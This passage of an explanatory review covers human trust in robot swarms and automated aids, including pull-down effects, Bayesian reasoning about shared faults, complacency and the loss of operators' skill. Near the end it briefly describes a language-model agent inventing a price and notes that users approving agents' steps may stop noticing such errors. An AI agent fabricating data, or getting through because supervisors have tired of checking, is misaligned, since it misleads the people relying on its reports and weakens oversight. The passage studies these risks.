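The second was Hamdan and colleagues' experiment with 23 people, who could redirect their swarm once and earned 10 cents for every target it found. Each search area contained 50 targets and 30 no-fly zones. The averages for the six levels of degradation were:

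| Share of robots degraded | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.41 | 3.12 | 3.09 |
| Willingness to rely on the swarm (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.39 | 3.13 | 3.37 | 3.05 | 3.22 |
| Time before changing its heading | 33 s | 19 s | 25 s | 26 s | 29 s | 14 s |

All three measures were highest at 5% degradation and lower at 50%, but none of the effects was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to settle the matter because the pandemic had cut recruitment short. The researchers calculated that 23 people gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if degradation explained at least 5% of the variation, and even that calculation relied on an assumption their data did not meet. In the sample, degradation explained about 4% of the variation in each rating, and the experiment could easily have missed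 a true effect of that size.

In the third experiment, reported in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024, first published online in 2022) again varied the share of degraded robots, this time with online participants. People were less willing to rely on more degraded swarms after the researchers controlled for the number of targets each swarm had found.

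An invented example shows why this adjustment can matter. Suppose willingness to rely on a swarm falls by 0.01 for every percentage point of degradation and rises by 0.02 for every target found. One swarm has 5% of its robots degraded and finds 20 targets, while another has 50% degraded but happens to find 40. Degradation lowers the second swarm's rating by 0.45 relative to the first, but the extra targets raise it by 0.40, so it ends up only 0.05 lower. A researcher who ignored the targets might conclude degradation hardly mattered.

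This could have helped hide an effect in Hamdan and colleagues' experiment, where participants steered the swarm and the same level of degradation could lead to quite different searches. The researchers suggest that a command's effect depends on when the participant gives it, so each swarm developed its own shape and path. Of two participants who had each lost a quarter of their robots, one might have been rating a compact swarm and the other a scattered one. The payments may also have drawn participants' attention to targets and away from lost robots.

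Together, the three results suggest that losing robots lowers trust modestly. The second experiment is consistent with this, since its averages mostly point the same way and it was unlikely to detect a small effect. It also makes a very large effect unlikely, at least when people steer the swarm themselves and have a stake in its success.

### Trust in the formation or in its results

In the 2020 experiment, the swarms with the largest share of degraded robots collected the most targets, yet viewers were least willing to rely on them in a future search. The viewers knew that the purpose was to collect targets, so if they had kept a running count of targets found, they should have trusted those swarms most.

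Their reaction may still have been sensible. The number of targets a swarm finds in one search depends partly on where the targets are, and a swarm that has lost half its robots may have no spare capacity for the next search. Someone deciding whether to use the swarm again could reasonably give the lost robots more weight than one lucky result. The question about future reliance does not show whether participants reasoned this way or simply disliked untidy formations.

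Capiola and colleagues asked more specific questions and found that, as degradation increased, participants thought the swarm was less cohesive, avoided obstacles less well, explored the terrain less efficiently and found fewer targets. The researchers take the last two findings, together with participants' lower willingness to rely on the swarm, as support for system-wide trust, in which people judge several agents as one unit. The ratings of targets found are useful because researchers can check them against the actual number. If people thought a degraded swarm had found fewer targets when it had found just as many as one that wasn't degraded, its appearance would have distorted their judgement.

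Evidence from swarms without faults also suggests that people pay attention to appearance. *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants searched for targets under three arrangements: they steered the swarm themselves, a search algorithm steered it, or control could pass between the two. *A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms* (Li, 2019) describes the experiment more fully. Twenty people each supervised 32 simulated robots in nine five-minute searches, three under each arrangement. They rated their trust on a slider from −10 to +10 at least every 30 seconds.

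| Who steered | Targets found (of 100) | Average trust | Correlation between trust and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 74.3 | 5.09 | −0.08 |
| Either, with switching | 66.4 | 4.01 | −0.01 |
| The algorithm | 55.6 | 2.57 | 0.14 |

Across the three arrangements, people gave the highest trust ratings where the swarm found the most targets. But this may be because they preferred to be in control. Li suggests that they disliked being excluded from decisions and could not see how the algorithm worked. Within each arrangement, trust had little relation to performance.

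The exception came when control could pass between the participant and the algorithm. Trust correlated with performance at 0.27 while the algorithm was steering, but at only 0.12, which was not statistically significant, while the participant was. Li, Nam and colleagues suggest that people notice performance better when they do not have to steer. Even at the higher correlation, performance accounted for only about 7% of the variation in trust.

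*Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* concludes that people tend to base their decisions on a swarm's physical characteristics because they cannot clearly perceive its performance. Two characteristics were useful for predicting trust. *Heading variance* measures how much the robots' directions differ, and the *convex hull* is the area that a rubber band stretched around the swarm would enclose. An operator can see at a glance whether the robots are moving together and how far they have spread out.

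But participants could probably perceive the swarm's performance, because their screen showed the total number of targets found and the number found in the last 15 seconds. In the arrangement with switching, an alert also appeared when the 15-second number fell below three. Participants may have been too busy steering to read the figures, or may have thought that a slow 15 seconds was weak evidence about the swarm. In either case, adding another number to the screen might not correct an operator's trust.

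The low correlations may also partly reflect a delay. Li fitted a model in which trust changes at once when the operator gives a command and again when she has taken in what the swarm does. The best-fitting delay was around ten seconds. If ratings reflect what the swarm was doing ten seconds earlier, comparing trust with performance at the same moment will make the connection look weaker than it is.

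Li's model used heading variance, the area of the convex hull and changes in the number of targets found, along with the operator's commands. Its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than that of two other models tested on the same searches. This supports combining the inputs, but it does not show how much each one contributed or whether people consciously used any of them. *A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control* also uses data from the 2018 experiment, so these publications analyze the same 20 people and are not independent confirmations.

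None of the robots in that experiment was faulty, so it cannot show how people react when a swarm loses members, but it helps explain the odd result from 2020. If people judge a swarm partly by whether it moves together, robots that fall out of formation can lower people's trust even while the search is going well.

### From trust to action

Lower trust matters in practice only if it changes what operators do. It apparently did not in Hamdan and colleagues' experiment, where neither trustworthiness ratings nor stated willingness to rely on the swarm correlated significantly with waiting times (the correlation for willingness was −0.10). *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, by Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, reports an experiment that led to the opposite conclusion.

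Thirty-two participants supervised a swarm of drones that searched for objects and recommended whether to collect each one, and they could accept or reject each recommendation. The researchers varied how often the recommendations were right and measured participants' trust and their reliance, which was the rate at which they accepted recommendations. Trust *mediated* the effect of reliability on reliance, meaning that more reliable recommendations led to more trust, and more trust went with more reliance.

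Researchers estimate a mediated effect by multiplying its two steps. Suppose better recommendations raise trust by 1 point and, among recommendations of equal quality, each extra point of trust goes with a 6-percentage-point rise in the acceptance rate. The effect through trust is then 6 percentage points. If the acceptance rate rose by 10 percentage points in total, the other 4 came about in some other way.

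The evidence for the second step is weaker than for the first because the researchers controlled reliability but could not directly set anyone's trust. A participant who noticed more correct recommendations might have reported more trust and also accepted more recommendations, without the trust causing the acceptance. Hussein and colleagues argue that trust has predictive power and is not a mere by-product of the interaction. Their analysis most directly supports the claim about predictive power, but it does not prove that raising an operator's trust would change her behaviour.

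Differences in measurement could account for much of the conflict between the two experiments:

| | Hamdan and colleagues | Hussein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 32 |
| What the researchers varied | Share of robots degraded | Reliability of recommendations |
| Action measured | Time until one change of heading | Accepting or rejecting recommendations |
| Meaning of the action | Unclear, since a delay may reflect trust or indecision | Clear, since accepting a recommendation means relying on it |
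| Connection with trust | None detected | Trust mediated the effect of reliability |

A person who accepts a recommendation is relying on the swarm at that moment, whatever her reasons. A change of heading is harder to interpret, since she may redirect the swarm because she trusts it to cope with a harder area. Hamdan and colleagues also recorded only one such choice per search, or six per person.

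Reliability also had no significant effect on response times in Hussein and colleagues' experiment. Trust may have opposite effects on response time in the two tasks, making an operator quick to accept a recommendation but slow to change a swarm's course.

Participants in the experiment by Nam and colleagues could take control from the algorithm or hand it back, and these switches provide a third kind of measure. Trust averaged 1.86 when participants made the switch themselves and 3.95 when the system made it for them. Participants therefore tended to switch control when their trust was low.

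Li also examined steering commands, which participants gave by drawing a line on the screen. Li treated short lines as corrections and long ones as orders to search a new area. Trust was slightly lower during corrections, at 4.79 compared with 5.11 when participants did all the steering and 3.45 compared with 4.04 when control could switch. The statistical tests make these differences look more certain than they are, because Li counted each of the 60 measurements per second as a separate observation, which produced more than a million data points from 20 people.

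The distinction between kinds of command is still useful. An operator may redirect a swarm because she has lost confidence in it or because she has finished searching one area and wants to move to another. If researchers count both as interventions, they will underestimate the connection between trust and action. In Hamdan and colleagues' experiment, a change of heading could have been made for either reason.

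Even when trust guides reliance, it may not lead operators to the right answers. In Hussein and colleagues' experiment, higher reliability led people to accept more of the correct recommendations but reject fewer of the wrong ones. For example, if a swarm makes 100 recommendations at 60% reliability, 40 are wrong, and an operator who catches 60% of those accepts 16. At 90% reliability, only 10 are wrong, and if she catches 30% of them, she accepts 7. She accepts fewer wrong recommendations from the more reliable swarm, but she is more likely to accept any given one.

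## How one agent's failures affect trust in the others

If drone 14 flies into a hedge, the operator will trust it less. Her trust in the other 19 drones, which have made no errors, may also fall. If she has *component-specific trust*, she judges each agent on its own record, so her trust in the other 19 doesn't change. If she has *system-wide trust*, the crash lowers her trust in all 20. Researchers call the drop in trust in the reliable agents the *pull-down effect*.

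Many people do something in between. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, review the earlier experiments and describe people who lose trust in the unreliable component and lose a smaller amount in the reliable ones. A simple formula can represent the whole range:

trust in an agent = (1 − w) × its own success rate + w × the group's average success rate

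Here w, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the weight a person puts on the group. The formula is only an illustration. Suppose four drones label vehicles in photographs. One is right 70% of the time and the other three are always right, so the group's average accuracy is 92.5%.

| Weight on the group (w) | Trust in the faulty drone | Trust in each sound drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (component-specific) | 70% | 100% |
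| 0.5 | 81% | 96% |
| 1 (fully system-wide) | 92.5% | 92.5% |

An operator who puts full weight on the group underrates each sound drone by 7.5 points and overrates the faulty one by 22.5. The term "pull-down" covers only the underrating. The overrating may be worse for an operator looking for a hidden fault, because she keeps accepting the faulty drone's labels.

Lopez and colleagues point out that any contamination between components counts as system-wide trust. A person with a w of 0.05 gets the same label as someone with a w of 1, so a finding that system-wide trust is widespread does not show how strong it is.

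### Gauges with one faulty aid

The earliest experiments found that trust could be specific to one component. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action. According to Lopez and colleagues, people's trust in that subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

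Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, reached the opposite conclusion. Participants seemed to combine their experience of two automated aids into a single impression of how reliable the whole system was. The 36 participants monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying an uncrewed aircraft. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability.

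Most later work cites the same pair's journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009; in print 2010). Rice, Winter and colleagues describe its design in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016). Participants checked two gauges for system errors during a simulated flight. They had aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and could agree with an aid or ignore it. An unreliable aid reduced trust in the reliable one. By the formula above, a person who fully pooled a perfect aid with a 75% aid would treat both as 87.5% reliable.

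When there were only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system, so it understandably affected people's view of the whole. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also removed the flying task and made the imperfect aid miss real failures instead of raising false alarms. Some participants received information about the aids and feedback on their performance. This helped them perform better overall, but they still largely treated the aids as a single system when depending on them.

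*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) reports the same pattern with four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback improved performance, but participants' rates of agreement with the aids remained largely system-wide rather than specific to each aid.

*Applying the Compliance Reliance Model to System Wide Trust* describes a further experiment with eight gauges, in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid still reduced dependence on the perfect ones, whether it raised false alarms or missed failures. If people had simply averaged the reliability of all eight aids, they would have judged each perfect aid about 96% reliable. They may therefore have given the faulty aid more than one-eighth of the weight, which would fit the evidence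 that failures often affect trust more than successes do.

False alarms spread more distrust than misses did. This was true for both *compliance* (acting on an aid's alarm) and *reliance* (here, leaving a gauge alone when its aid is silent). One possible reason is that a false alarm draws attention to the aid, whereas a person who overlooks a miss has no reason to blame the aid. If so, a silent failure in one drone would cause little distrust of the others.

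All these aids gave advice about gauges. They did not move, act on their own or affect one another, so the results may not carry over to groups of robots.

### Drones with one inaccurate member

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, studied this question in a simulation of four uncrewed aircraft, each with software that classified targets as enemy or friendly. When one aircraft was inaccurate and participants had information about performance, they rated the other three as less trustworthy, although those three were always correct. Participants also made more mistakes, checked the software's answers more often and spent longer on each check.

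*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes in more detail an experiment with the same basic design, possibly the same one. The aircraft flew to their targets without help, and 161 students decided whether to accept each aircraft's classification of its target. They could first look at a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds, or accept the answer without looking. For half the students, one aircraft was right only 70% of the time. Half the students learned each aircraft's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every response, while the others got neither.

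Students without this information gave all four aircraft similar trust ratings and checked each aircraft's answers about equally often, even when one aircraft was inaccurate. Students with the information gave ratings that better matched each aircraft's accuracy. Their performance improved only slightly, and Shaw concludes that the information did not remove the system-wide effect.

This is compatible with Walliser and colleagues' finding that sound aircraft still received lower ratings when people were given information. In the formula, reducing w from 1 to 0.5 widens the gap between the ratings of faulty and sound aircraft, but the sound ones still score below 100%. Lopez and colleagues interpret the result as showing that feedback helped people tell the aircraft apart, but not enough for them to judge each one separately.

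The uninformed students' similar ratings are harder to interpret. They may have known which aircraft made the mistakes and held them against all four, or they may not have known which one it was. In the second case, rating the aircraft alike was the best they could do, because someone who knows that 7.5% of the answers are wrong, but not which aircraft they come from, should expect each aircraft to be right 92.5% of the time. Operators can form component-specific trust only if they can trace failures to particular agents, which they often can't do when faults are hidden.

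### Fighter pilots in a simulator

The pull-down effect did not appear when Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and two contractors tested 13 experienced fighter pilots. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes the experiment, which the researchers published as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* Each pilot flew six scenarios with four uncrewed aircraft in a realistic cockpit simulator. The pilots had to watch the aircraft for errors, report anything unusual and choose one to strike a ground target.

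One of the aircraft was unreliable in four of the six scenarios, and all were reliable in the other two. Pilots found the unreliable aircraft more demanding to supervise, but its presence did not significantly reduce their trust in the others.

This is weak evidence that the effect was absent. If the researchers had compared each pilot's average trust in sound aircraft with and without a faulty one present, 13 pilots would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust only if the average drop was at least about 0.85 standard deviations of that difference across pilots. They could easily have missed a smaller effect. Each pilot judged 24 aircraft, which makes the individual averages more precise but does not enlarge the sample of pilots. Lyons told Dolan that the study needs replication with other people and in other settings.

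The result does make a very large effect unlikely for pilots doing this task. It also comes from people who work in a related job, whereas most earlier participants were students.

### Expertise, workload and distinct-looking agents

Expertise could explain why the pilots judged each aircraft separately. Lopez and colleagues note that most studies in this field use undergraduates who spend about an hour or less with the system. Only three of the studies they reviewed, including Lee and Moray's two, ran over several days, and all three found some component-specific trust. People may start by judging the whole system and learn to judge its parts separately as they gain experience.

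The evidence for this is indirect. Lopez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Foroughi and others that found a pull-down effect among military cadets, who may already have known something about the automation. Lyons and his colleagues tested only pilots, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task. The task required the pilots to look for errors and choose one aircraft over the others. Students might also have judged the aircraft separately if they had been forced to compare them.

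Workload may contribute to system-wide trust, but it does not explain the pattern across experiments. Lopez and colleagues suggest that heavy workload and time pressure may push people towards system-wide trust, because people who are too busy to do the work themselves have little choice about how to use the automation. But Rice and Geels found system-wide trust even after they removed the flying task, and the fighter pilots did not show it although they were busy.

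Another possibility is that people confuse agents that look alike. Kluck and others tested this in 2018 with four uncrewed aircraft that either looked similar or differed in colour, size and wing shape. According to Lopez and colleagues, people showed system-wide trust in both cases. Lyons and his colleagues gave some aircraft different kinds of names and suggested that they had different capabilities, but this made no detectable difference either. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about those capabilities.

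Lopez and colleagues tried giving the agents different voices. In their experiment, 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms. They could move the sliders themselves or leave a room to a voice assistant, which then announced whether it had succeeded. For half the students one assistant handled every room, and for the other half each room had its own assistant with its own name and voice. All four rooms worked perfectly for 12 trials. During the next 48, the living-room system failed 40% of the time. Students rated their trust in each room's system from 0 to 100 after each stage:

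| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty in the second stage) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room, while with one voice it changed for every room. Lopez and colleagues take this as a sign that one voice encouraged system-wide trust and four voices encouraged component-specific trust. But with one voice, trust in the fault-free rooms rose, whereas a pull-down effect would have lowered it. After the second stage, students with one voice rated the fault-free rooms an average of 44 points above the faulty one, compared with 18 points for students with four voices. By that measure, students with one voice were better at telling the faulty system from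 the others.

The researchers acknowledge that students with one voice may instead have been bringing their low initial trust closer to the reliable systems' perfect record. Experience alone cannot explain why only they did so, since both groups had the same number of trials. The number of voices had no significant effect on how students changed their use of the assistants. Taken together, the two groups used the reliable systems more and the faulty one less.

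These experiments do not show that making agents look or sound different reduces the pull-down effect. A distinctive appearance makes it easier to remember which agent failed, but it gives no information about whether the others have the same fault, because drones of different colours can run the same defective software.

### Different people, different reactions

An average can also hide opposite reactions. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Chung and Yang in which participants evaluated one agent in the presence of another. Some participants showed *assimilation*, in which their trust in one agent moved towards their trust in the other. Others showed *contrast*, in which it moved away, so that a sound agent looked better beside a faulty one. Assimilation was more common than contrast, and some participants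 showed no bias.

Suppose a faulty agent joins a sound one, and five of ten people lower their trust in the sound agent by 10 points, three don't change it, and two raise it by 10 points. The average falls by 3 points, although nobody's trust changed by that amount. A small average drop could therefore mean that trust fell slightly in everyone or sharply in half of them. A designer who tried to correct for the drop in everyone would worsen the contrast bias of the two people whose trust rose.

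Some of this variety may be noise. If people had no bias but their ratings varied randomly, some would appear to show assimilation and about as many would show contrast. The excess of assimilation is therefore better evidence of a real tendency than the presence of all three patterns.

Rice and colleagues looked for traits that might predict whose distrust of one failed device spreads most widely to others. They asked 94 people online to imagine a four-hour flight, and some of them read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. All of them then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. A second survey asked 120 people to imagine a rental car, in some cases with a faulty low-fuel light. People who read about a failure trusted the failed device less, and Rice and colleagues report that they also trusted the other devices less.

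The only characteristic that predicted the loss of trust in the other devices was how negatively people said they felt when automation fails. It accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. But people described these feelings after reading the story and rating the devices, so their answers may partly reflect the same reaction. Rice and colleagues also conclude that the effect appears regardless of age, gender or income. Their samples were too small to establish this with certainty, since the flight analysis covered only 49 people and could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.4.

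### When one failure is evidence about the rest

Whether one agent's failure should lower trust in the others depends on how likely the same cause is to affect them. An airline that fails to maintain its oxygen masks, for example, may also neglect its landing gear. Yet researchers often treat the spread of distrust as a mistake, and Rice and colleagues write of people who "succumb" to it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that all 20 drones share a defect, in which case each fails half its tasks. Otherwise each drone fails 5% of its tasks, independently of the rest. Before any drone flies, the operator should expect any one of them to fail with probability

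0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

Drone 14 then fails its first task. Out of 1,000 such groups, 100 would share the defect, and drone 14 would fail in 50 of those. It would also fail in 45 of the other 900. The probability of a shared defect therefore rises from 10% to 50 out of 95, or 53%. The probability that another drone will fail its next task becomes

0.53 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.05 ≈ 0.29

The operator should now expect drone 3 to fail about three times as often as she previously expected, although she has not seen it do anything. Because the drones may have a common-cause fault, it is sensible for her to generalize this way, and she would be ignoring evidence if she kept her trust in the other 19 at its old level.

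If she knows instead that the drones' faults are independent and that each sound drone fails exactly 5% of its tasks, drone 14's failure should not change her expectations for drone 3. She needs to know both the independence and the rate. Suppose the drones are a new model whose faults are independent, but she thinks their failure rate is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. She should expect a failure 12.5% of the time. After one failure, the 20% rate is four times as likely as the 5% rate. Her expected rate for every other drone rises to 17% because she has learned something about the model, even though no defect has spread.

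Successes by the other drones should reverse the change. In the shared-defect example, a drone completes a task with probability 0.5 if the defect is present and 0.95 if it is not, so each success by another drone cuts the odds of a shared defect nearly in half. After five successes, the probability of a shared defect has fallen from 53% to about 4%, and the expected failure rate of another drone has fallen from 29% to 7%, which is lower than before drone 14 failed. An operator who still distrusted every drone after dozens of successful flights would have overreacted, even if her first reaction was right.

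Finding the cause of the failure can show sooner whether the drones share a defect. If a bird hit drone 14, its failure is no evidence of a shared defect, and the expected failure rate for the others goes back to 9.5%. If the cause was a mistake in software that all 20 drones run, the operator can put the probability of a shared defect at 100% and expect each drone to fail half its tasks.

The same reasoning applies to the energy manager's software agents. If the planner, the researcher and the checker all run on the same language model and the researcher invents a price, that is some reason to doubt what the other two produce. There is less reason if the researcher failed only because it lacked the password for the contract. None of the experiments on gauges or aircraft tested agents of this kind.

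### Telling error from sound inference

The experiments differ in how much participants knew about the other agents, and so in how far their trust should have fallen:

| Experiment | What people knew about the other agents | Should trust in them fall? | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined flight and rental car (Rice and colleagues) | Nothing about their reliability | Yes, to some degree | Trust fell |
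| Four aircraft, no information (Shaw) | What they could learn from brief looks at photographs | Yes, unless they could identify the faulty one | Similar trust in all four |
| Four aircraft, with information (Walliser and colleagues; Shaw) | Accuracy information, plus feedback in Shaw's account | No | Ratings separated, but the sound aircraft still lost trust |
| Four gauges, with information (Geels and colleagues) | Information and feedback about the aids | No, if they knew which aids were perfect | Agreement remained largely system-wide |
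| Fighter pilots (Lyons and others) | What they saw while monitoring each aircraft | Only if they suspected a shared fault | No significant fall |

The imagined failures are the weakest evidence that people were wrong to lose trust. People had no performance record for the autopilot or the landing gear to weigh against the failed masks, so a modest loss of trust was reasonable. Their ratings could still have fallen too far, but nobody can tell without knowing how often such faults occur together.

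The strongest case comes from the experiments in which people knew that the other agents were perfect. A participant who believes that three aircraft are 100% accurate has no reason to trust them less because the fourth is wrong 30% of the time. She might doubt the accuracy figures, especially if she has just watched the fourth aircraft fail. But feedback after each response would show her that the other three kept getting their answers right, which should gradually remove the doubt. A loss of trust that persists after many such trials is hard to justify.

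To test whether people consider the cause of a failure when judging the other agents, researchers could tell one group that all the agents run the same software and another that each agent's faults are independent, then show both groups the same failure. If people reason well, the first group would lose much more trust in the other agents than the second. If both groups lost the same amount, they would be generalizing without regard to the cause. An experiment that only shows a fall in trust cannot distinguish these cases.

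In a robot swarm, a faulty robot can hold back healthy ones. An operator may therefore be right to expect less from the healthy robots around a stalled one, but wrong to conclude that they are faulty too. Capiola and colleagues found that people trusted swarms less when more of the robots were degraded, but because people rated the whole swarm, the results do not show whether they also lost trust in the robots that still worked.

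## Deciding when to check and when to intervene

An operator who has doubts about her drones can open some of their photographs, call the drones home or leave them flying. Her choice affects what she can learn. A smeared lens on one drone shows up only in its photographs, so her belief about the group depends partly on how often she has checked the photographs.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone smeared the lens before the first survey of the season. The operator sometimes glances through the drone's photographs after a survey, and each glance has a 20% chance of revealing a smear. After 20 surveys she has noticed nothing wrong. If the glances are independent, Bayes' rule gives these results:

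| Surveys after which she looked | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she would have overlooked a smear | 100% | 64% | 11% | 1% |
| Chance that the lens is smeared | 5% | 3.3% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

If she never looked, she learns nothing about the lens from the 20 quiet surveys. But in Guo and Yang's model, her trust would rise by the same amount in all four cases.

This can lead to a loop. After a quiet month the operator trusts the drones more, so she opens fewer photographs and spends the time on other work. If a lens then gets smeared, she is less likely to find out, and the next month will probably seem quiet too. Her trust rises again, and she checks even less. The loop may continue until a client complains.

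### Missed failures in a flight simulator

Researchers call it *complacency* when people monitor automation too little because it seems to be working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, describe their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants were supposed to catch themselves.

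The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied.

When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The failures were easy enough to see, so people who missed them were probably attending to something else. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also gives attention a central role in complacency.

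The loop explains only part of this result. It predicts that people will check a good routine too little, but a poor one should keep their trust low and make them check more. The constant condition included both good and poor routines. Perhaps people settle into a pattern of checking when reliability stays constant, whether high or low, and look again when it changes. If so, people would check too little on drones that perform the same way every week, even mediocre ones. But this experiment involved one automatic routine, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a swarm.

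### How often a careful operator would check

Moray, who ran the pasteurization experiments with Lee, objected to the idea of complacency because an operator with several jobs can't watch everything, and a reliable system deserves only an occasional look. She will therefore miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. To show that she is complacent, researchers must find that she checks less often than an optimal observer would. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance, in its article *Complacency*, quotes a warning by Moray and Inagaki that supposedly complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

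The optimum depends on what checks and faults cost. Suppose a thorough check of a drone's photographs takes £20 worth of the operator's time and always reveals a smear. A smeared lens spoils £400 worth of photographs per survey, and the lens gets smeared about once in 1,000 surveys. If the operator checks after every n surveys, a smear spoils (n + 1)/2 surveys on average before she finds it. Her average cost per survey is therefore about

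20/n + 0.001 × 400 × (n + 1)/2

| Surveys between checks (n) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking, per survey | £20.00 | £4.00 | £2.00 | £1.00 |
| Cost of spoiled photographs, per survey | £0.40 | £1.20 | £2.20 | £4.20 |
| Total | £20.40 | £5.20 | £4.20 | £5.20 |

She should check after every tenth survey. A smear will then spoil five or six surveys on average before she discovers it. Checking more often wouldn't save enough surveys to justify the extra checks, though someone who looked only at the spoiled surveys might call her complacent. If smears were ten times as common, she should check after about every third survey.

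*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes this kind of comparison for a flight simulation. It models how efficiently people divide their attention and compares participants in earlier experiments with the most efficient strategy. Those with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. This seems to support the claim that they were complacent, especially since the best strategy in this model, unlike in the drone example, didn't depend on the automation's reliability. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make it less efficient as trust builds up.

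Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that people miss more failures when reliability is constant, but it does not establish that they checked less than they should have. An employer needs to know whether operators check too little, because reminders may help if they do. If they already check optimally and still miss too many faults, the employer has to make faults rarer or checks cheaper. In the example, cutting the cost of a check from £20 to £5 would shorten the best interval between checks from ten surveys to five.

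### Rare faults and long watches

Even when an operator is looking at the right screen, she is more likely to overlook a fault if faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of the targets to missing 30%. They would miss fewer targets in total (3 per 1,000 images instead of 35), but they would be about four times as likely to miss any given target.

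Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, and that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. The people in Capiola and colleagues' experiment saw degraded robots in nearly every clip, so they probably noticed degradation more often than they would have in a swarm that seldom fails.

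One explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they stop searching too soon. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, many misses happen because people never look at the target before deciding that it is absent. This explanation suits searching a stack of X-ray images better than monitoring a live map, which an operator keeps watching. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* favours a different explanation, that when targets are rare, an item has to stand out more before people respond to it. If this applies to swarms, an operator who rarely sees faults may need a dot to lag further behind before she notices it, and telling her to search for longer would help little.

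In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge discussed operators who monitor automated industrial plants for unlikely faults. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about the paper, applies this to drivers who are expected to take control of a self-driving car in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms have to do this monitoring, but an alarm can't detect a hidden fault unless someone has found a way to measure it.

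Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored efficiently when they had no other task. This doesn't contradict the point above, since their sessions lasted only 30 minutes and a survey operator may watch for a whole working day.

Bainbridge also argued that automation erodes the skills operators need to take over when it fails. To take over a process successfully, they have to understand how it works and what state it is in. They learn how it works by running it and seeing the results, but now the automation runs it. Finding out its current state takes time, which they may not have in an emergency. The unusual situations that require them to take over also demand more skill than ordinary operation.

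An operator who has not flown a drone by hand for a year might therefore correctly suspect a weak motor but handle the recovery badly. She may also be worse at recognizing the fault, because she no longer remembers how a healthy drone handles in a gust.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to software agents. These agents often ask the user to approve their next step. After many requests, users may develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

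Approval requests also affect what a supervisor looks at. The energy manager might approve every file his agents ask to open and never see the invented electricity price, because none of the requests concerned it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own experience. It gives good reasons to expect that supervising agents weakens people's ability to supervise them, but it does not measure how quickly this happens.

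### Workload when a swarm changes size

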